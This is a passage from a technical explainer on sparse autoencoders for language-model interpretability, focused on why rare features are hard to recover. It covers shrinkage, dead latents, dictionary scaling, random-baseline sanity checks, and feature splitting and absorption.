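where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty on the activations.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied this method to a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer.

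The encoder has the same trouble with overlapping directions as the toy model's readout. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* illustrates this with a wet lawn that could be caused by rain, which also wets the roof, or by a sprinkler, which doesn't. If the lawn is fairly wet and the roof reading is ambiguous, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 29%. If the roof is clearly wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, because rain already explains the wet lawn. The best encoder that uses one weighted sum per cause gives the sprinkler 14% in the first case and 6% in the second. An encoder that revises its estimates over several steps can do better, because each latent can take into account what the others have already explained.

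However, a better encoder is not enough if the dictionary is wrong. The same work cites an experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who kept a trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with a step-by-step search. The search did not close the gap in feature recovery, so they identified dictionary learning as the bottleneck.

### Separating presence from strength

The L1 penalty makes the recovered values too small. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction for a feature of strength x, and no other feature is active. Its loss is (x − z)² + λz, which is smallest at

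z = x − λ/2

If λ is 0.2, the latent outputs 0.7 for a strength of 0.8 and 0 for any strength below 0.1. A threshold in the toy model also shrinks values, but the L1 penalty does so even when there is no interference to remove.

The problem arises because one penalty controls both whether a latent fires and how strongly. JumpReLU separates the two by leaving values above a cut-off unchanged. Each latent learns its own cut-off, and the training penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Small changes to a cut-off usually don't change that count, so training has to use an approximate gradient.

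A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. If three latents have activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and k is 2, they become 0.8, 0.5 and 0. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. A Gated autoencoder computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and penalises only the first. According to Shi and colleagues, most of the Gated design's improvement in reconstruction comes from better directions, and only a small part comes from removing shrinkage.

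### Why a limited dictionary leaves rare features out

The L1 penalty does not discriminate against rare features. If a feature has strength x whenever it is active and p is its firing probability, giving it a latent of its own lowers the expected loss by

p(x − λ/2)²

This is positive for every p as long as x is greater than λ/2, so with unlimited latents and perfect training, every feature that strong would be worth including. When the number of latents is limited, a rare feature is worth including only if giving it a latent lowers the loss more than using that latent for a small improvement to common features.

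For example, with x = 1 and λ = 0.2, a latent that represents a feature firing once in a million tokens lowers the average loss by about 0.0000008. If the latent instead slightly refines the representation of a feature active on 1% of tokens, lowering the loss by 0.01 each time, the average reduction is 0.0001, more than 100 times as large.

Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. When researchers also trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's output and later activations, it used only two latents there.

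Sharing dimensions may make rare features even harder to recover. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives an exact solution for layers in which features form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy model. The more features interfere with one another, the more the autoencoder shrinks their values, some almost to zero. In the toy models with unequal frequencies, rarer features got a smaller share of the dimensions, so this shrinkage should mainly affect them.

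### How often must a concept occur?

Templeton and colleagues measured how the size of a dictionary affects which concepts it contains. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt that named it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept.

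As *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports, the chance of finding a latent rose with how often the concept's name occurred in the training text. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fire at all. This held for all three dictionaries:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
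| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues extrapolated that recovering a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If learning each latent also requires a fixed number of occurrences of its concept, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of features.

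These figures describe one training method from 2024 and may not hold for other methods. The autoencoders were trained on text that closely resembled Claude's own training text, which makes it hard to tell whether a missing concept was absent from the model or only from the dictionary. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them, so the missing boroughs, at least, were absent only from the dictionary.

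A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, because other latents can combine to represent it. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for New York state would together identify New York City. The most distinctive rare features are the hardest to rebuild this way because they share the least with anything in the dictionary.

### Latents that never fire

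A dead latent never fires, so it gets no gradient, like the silent units in the toy model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that up to 90% of latents died when the researchers did nothing to prevent it.

One remedy for dead latents is to start each encoder row at its latent's dictionary direction and train dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Shi and colleagues report that this kept the share of dead latents to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. If the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude had had the same share, and the relation above still held, its threshold would have been about one in 31 million instead of one in 12 million. Another remedy, resampling, periodically redirects dead latents towards parts of the input that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

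A latent for a very rare feature can easily look dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. A working latent for a feature that is active on one in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of being counted as dead, and one for a feature ten times rarer has a 90% chance. Resampling latents after too short a wait may therefore erase rare features that the dictionary has learned.

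Even live latents learn rare features slowly, as in the toy model. Most autoencoders are trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its typical size. An idealised calculation in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* shows that, even with Adam, a feature with p = one in a million takes at least 100 times as long to learn as one with p = 0.01. BeFOND, the paper's method of correcting for rarity, also replaces the usual encoder with the kind of repeated estimation that handles the wet-lawn example.

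The researchers tested several designs on synthetic data with 16,384 features, 768 dimensions and one latent per feature. The table's F1 scores measure how well latents detected the rarest quarter of the features. Missed and false detections both lower the score, and 1 is perfect. The ReLU design uses an L1 penalty. Matryoshka trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, and matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, subtracting what each explains before picking the next.

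| Design | Dead latents | F1 on rare features | Dead latents, improved training | F1, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.19 | 367 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.30 | 504 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.41 | 495 | 0.85 |
| ReLU | 149 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 0.82 | – | – |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.95 | – | – |

The improved versions combined measures to reduce dead latents with a falling learning rate and a different sparsity target, so the gain does not come from live latents alone. The ReLU design had few dead latents but a mediocre score, so keeping latents alive is not enough either. Still, the table shows that much of the failure on rare features comes from how people train autoencoders rather than from the method itself.

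The test was easier than a real case because it supplied exactly one latent per feature. For a real model, nobody knows how many latents to provide. On Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, BeFOND's single latents also detected concepts better than those of the other designs. But BeFOND trained on only 50 million tokens, in which a feature with p = one in a million occurs about 50 times, and the tests did not measure rare concepts separately.

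### Looking where rare concepts are common

An alternative to enlarging the dictionary is to train it on text in which the feature is not rare. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample of text about a subject, search a large collection for similar passages, and continue training a general autoencoder on them. For physics, they expanded about 9,200 tokens of sample text into 13.9 million. The specialised dictionary covered more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

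They also changed the loss so that inputs with large errors count more. If Lᵢ is the loss on input i, ordinary training minimises the average of Lᵢ. The tilted loss is instead

(1/t) log( average of e^(tLᵢ) )

With t = 2, a thousand inputs with a loss of 1 and one input with a loss of 5 have a tilted loss of 1.69 and an ordinary average loss of 1.004. The one input therefore affects the tilted loss much more than the average. But the tilted loss gives more weight to any badly reconstructed input, including noisy or unusual text that contains no rare feature. According to Muhamed and colleagues, training with it produces broader latents that capture more rare concepts but give less precise control over each.

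In their main practical test, a classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then removed the latents that encoded gender. Accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with a general autoencoder and 88.5% with a specialised one. After they retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialised autoencoder lost most of its advantage. Gender is also not a rare concept, so this test shows the value of relevant training text more than the recovery of rare features.

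The method works only for subjects that someone thinks to look for, so it misses unexpected features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* uses target firing rates to reserve some groups of latents for rare features, so no one has to choose a subject first.

### Do random dictionaries do as well?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes two of the strongest criticisms of the method. One comes from synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, where about 20 features were active at once and firing probabilities ranged from about 0.06 down to 0.000003. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the features.

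These results are compatible because firing probabilities are uneven across features. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss more than half of the features with almost no loss in reconstruction.

However, the synthetic layer was very crowded. It had 100 dimensions, but by the earlier estimate for on/off features in random directions, a readout with one threshold needs about 835 to identify 20 active features out of 3,200 without mistakes. Even the correct dictionary would therefore have given poor readings. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the task was possible and unequal frequencies made it harder.

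The other criticism concerns real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping parts of them random. They fixed the dictionary directions, fixed the encoder weights, or let each dictionary direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These are the scores for BatchTopK:

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near their start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
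|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the latents also predicted when the latents fired, scoring almost as high for latents whose directions were still near their random starting points as for fully trained ones (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't show that an autoencoder has found a model's features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders.

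The conclusion seems right, but the baselines are less random than they sound. Latents kept "near their start" need only a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial random direction. A latent can meet this limit and still have a component of 0.6 along a real feature, almost 30 times the typical overlap between random directions in this layer. When only the dictionary is constrained, training can also freely adjust when each latent fires, which the detection and description scores depend on. Fixing the encoder is a harder test, and it lowered every score in the table. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on all four measures.

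These scores on Gemma provide very little evidence about whether rare features can be recovered. The detection tests used subjects such as professions, languages and news topics, and the description test excluded latents that fired less than once in a million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues did look at rarely firing latents in CLIP, a model that processes images. In two of the four layers, some trained latents had clearer meanings than random ones, but in the other two many were ambiguous.

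### Splitting, absorption and different runs

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent features that the smaller one missed, but others split a feature it already had into more specific ones. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. This feature splitting affects rare features because it uses latents that could have represented something new. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

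Splitting also means the number of latents is not a count of features. Transcoders are sparse models that imitate an MLP instead of reconstructing a layer. In those described by Shi and colleagues, the number of live latents rose with the size of the dictionary. Researchers using another method, which divides a network's weights into parts, found 6,500 to 7,000 active parts in a small language model even when they allowed eight times as many. This suggests that splitting may depend as much on the method as on the network.

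In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose one latent stands for words beginning with Q and another for "quartz". If their directions are at right angles and both fire with strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single "quartz" latent that points along the sum of the two directions needs a strength of only 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by silencing the Q latent on "quartz". The Q latent then looks like a reliable detector but fails on particular words.

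Matryoshka autoencoders make absorption less likely because the general latents have to reconstruct the input without the specific ones. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

Rare features do not seem to be absorbed more than common ones, at least among features for a word's first letter. *C²R* (2026), which adds a training penalty to reduce splitting and absorption, compared all 26 letters. Absorption was below 0.1 for Q, J and X, and if anything it increased slightly with letter frequency. But even Q begins many words, so we can't infer from this what happens to a feature that occurs once in a million tokens.

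The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Rare features probably vary the most between runs. If thousands of them would each lower the loss by about the same tiny amount, which ones get a latent can depend on chance, as it did among the identical features of the toy model. Comparing runs could therefore help find more rare features, but agreement between runs would be a poor test of whether a rare feature is real.

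Even a feature that appears in every run may not be something the network has learned. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders found features in transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

### The part that stays unexplained

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the layer's variance unexplained, and the unexplained part can be important. Shi and colleagues describe a study of how a small language model handles grammar, in which removing the unexplained part of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

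Much of the unexplained variance is more likely to come from inaccurate values and directions, or from structure that is not a sparse sum of directions, than from rare features. Rare features could explain all of it only if there were an enormous number of them. If about 300 active latents account for 65% of the variance, the remaining 35% would correspond to about 160 more features of the same strength active on each token. If each of these were active on one token in a million, the network would need 160 million of them.

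Conversely, a dictionary could leave only a small remainder and still lack the rare features. Leaving out 100,000 features that each fire once in a million tokens would reduce explained variance by only about 0.02 percentage points.
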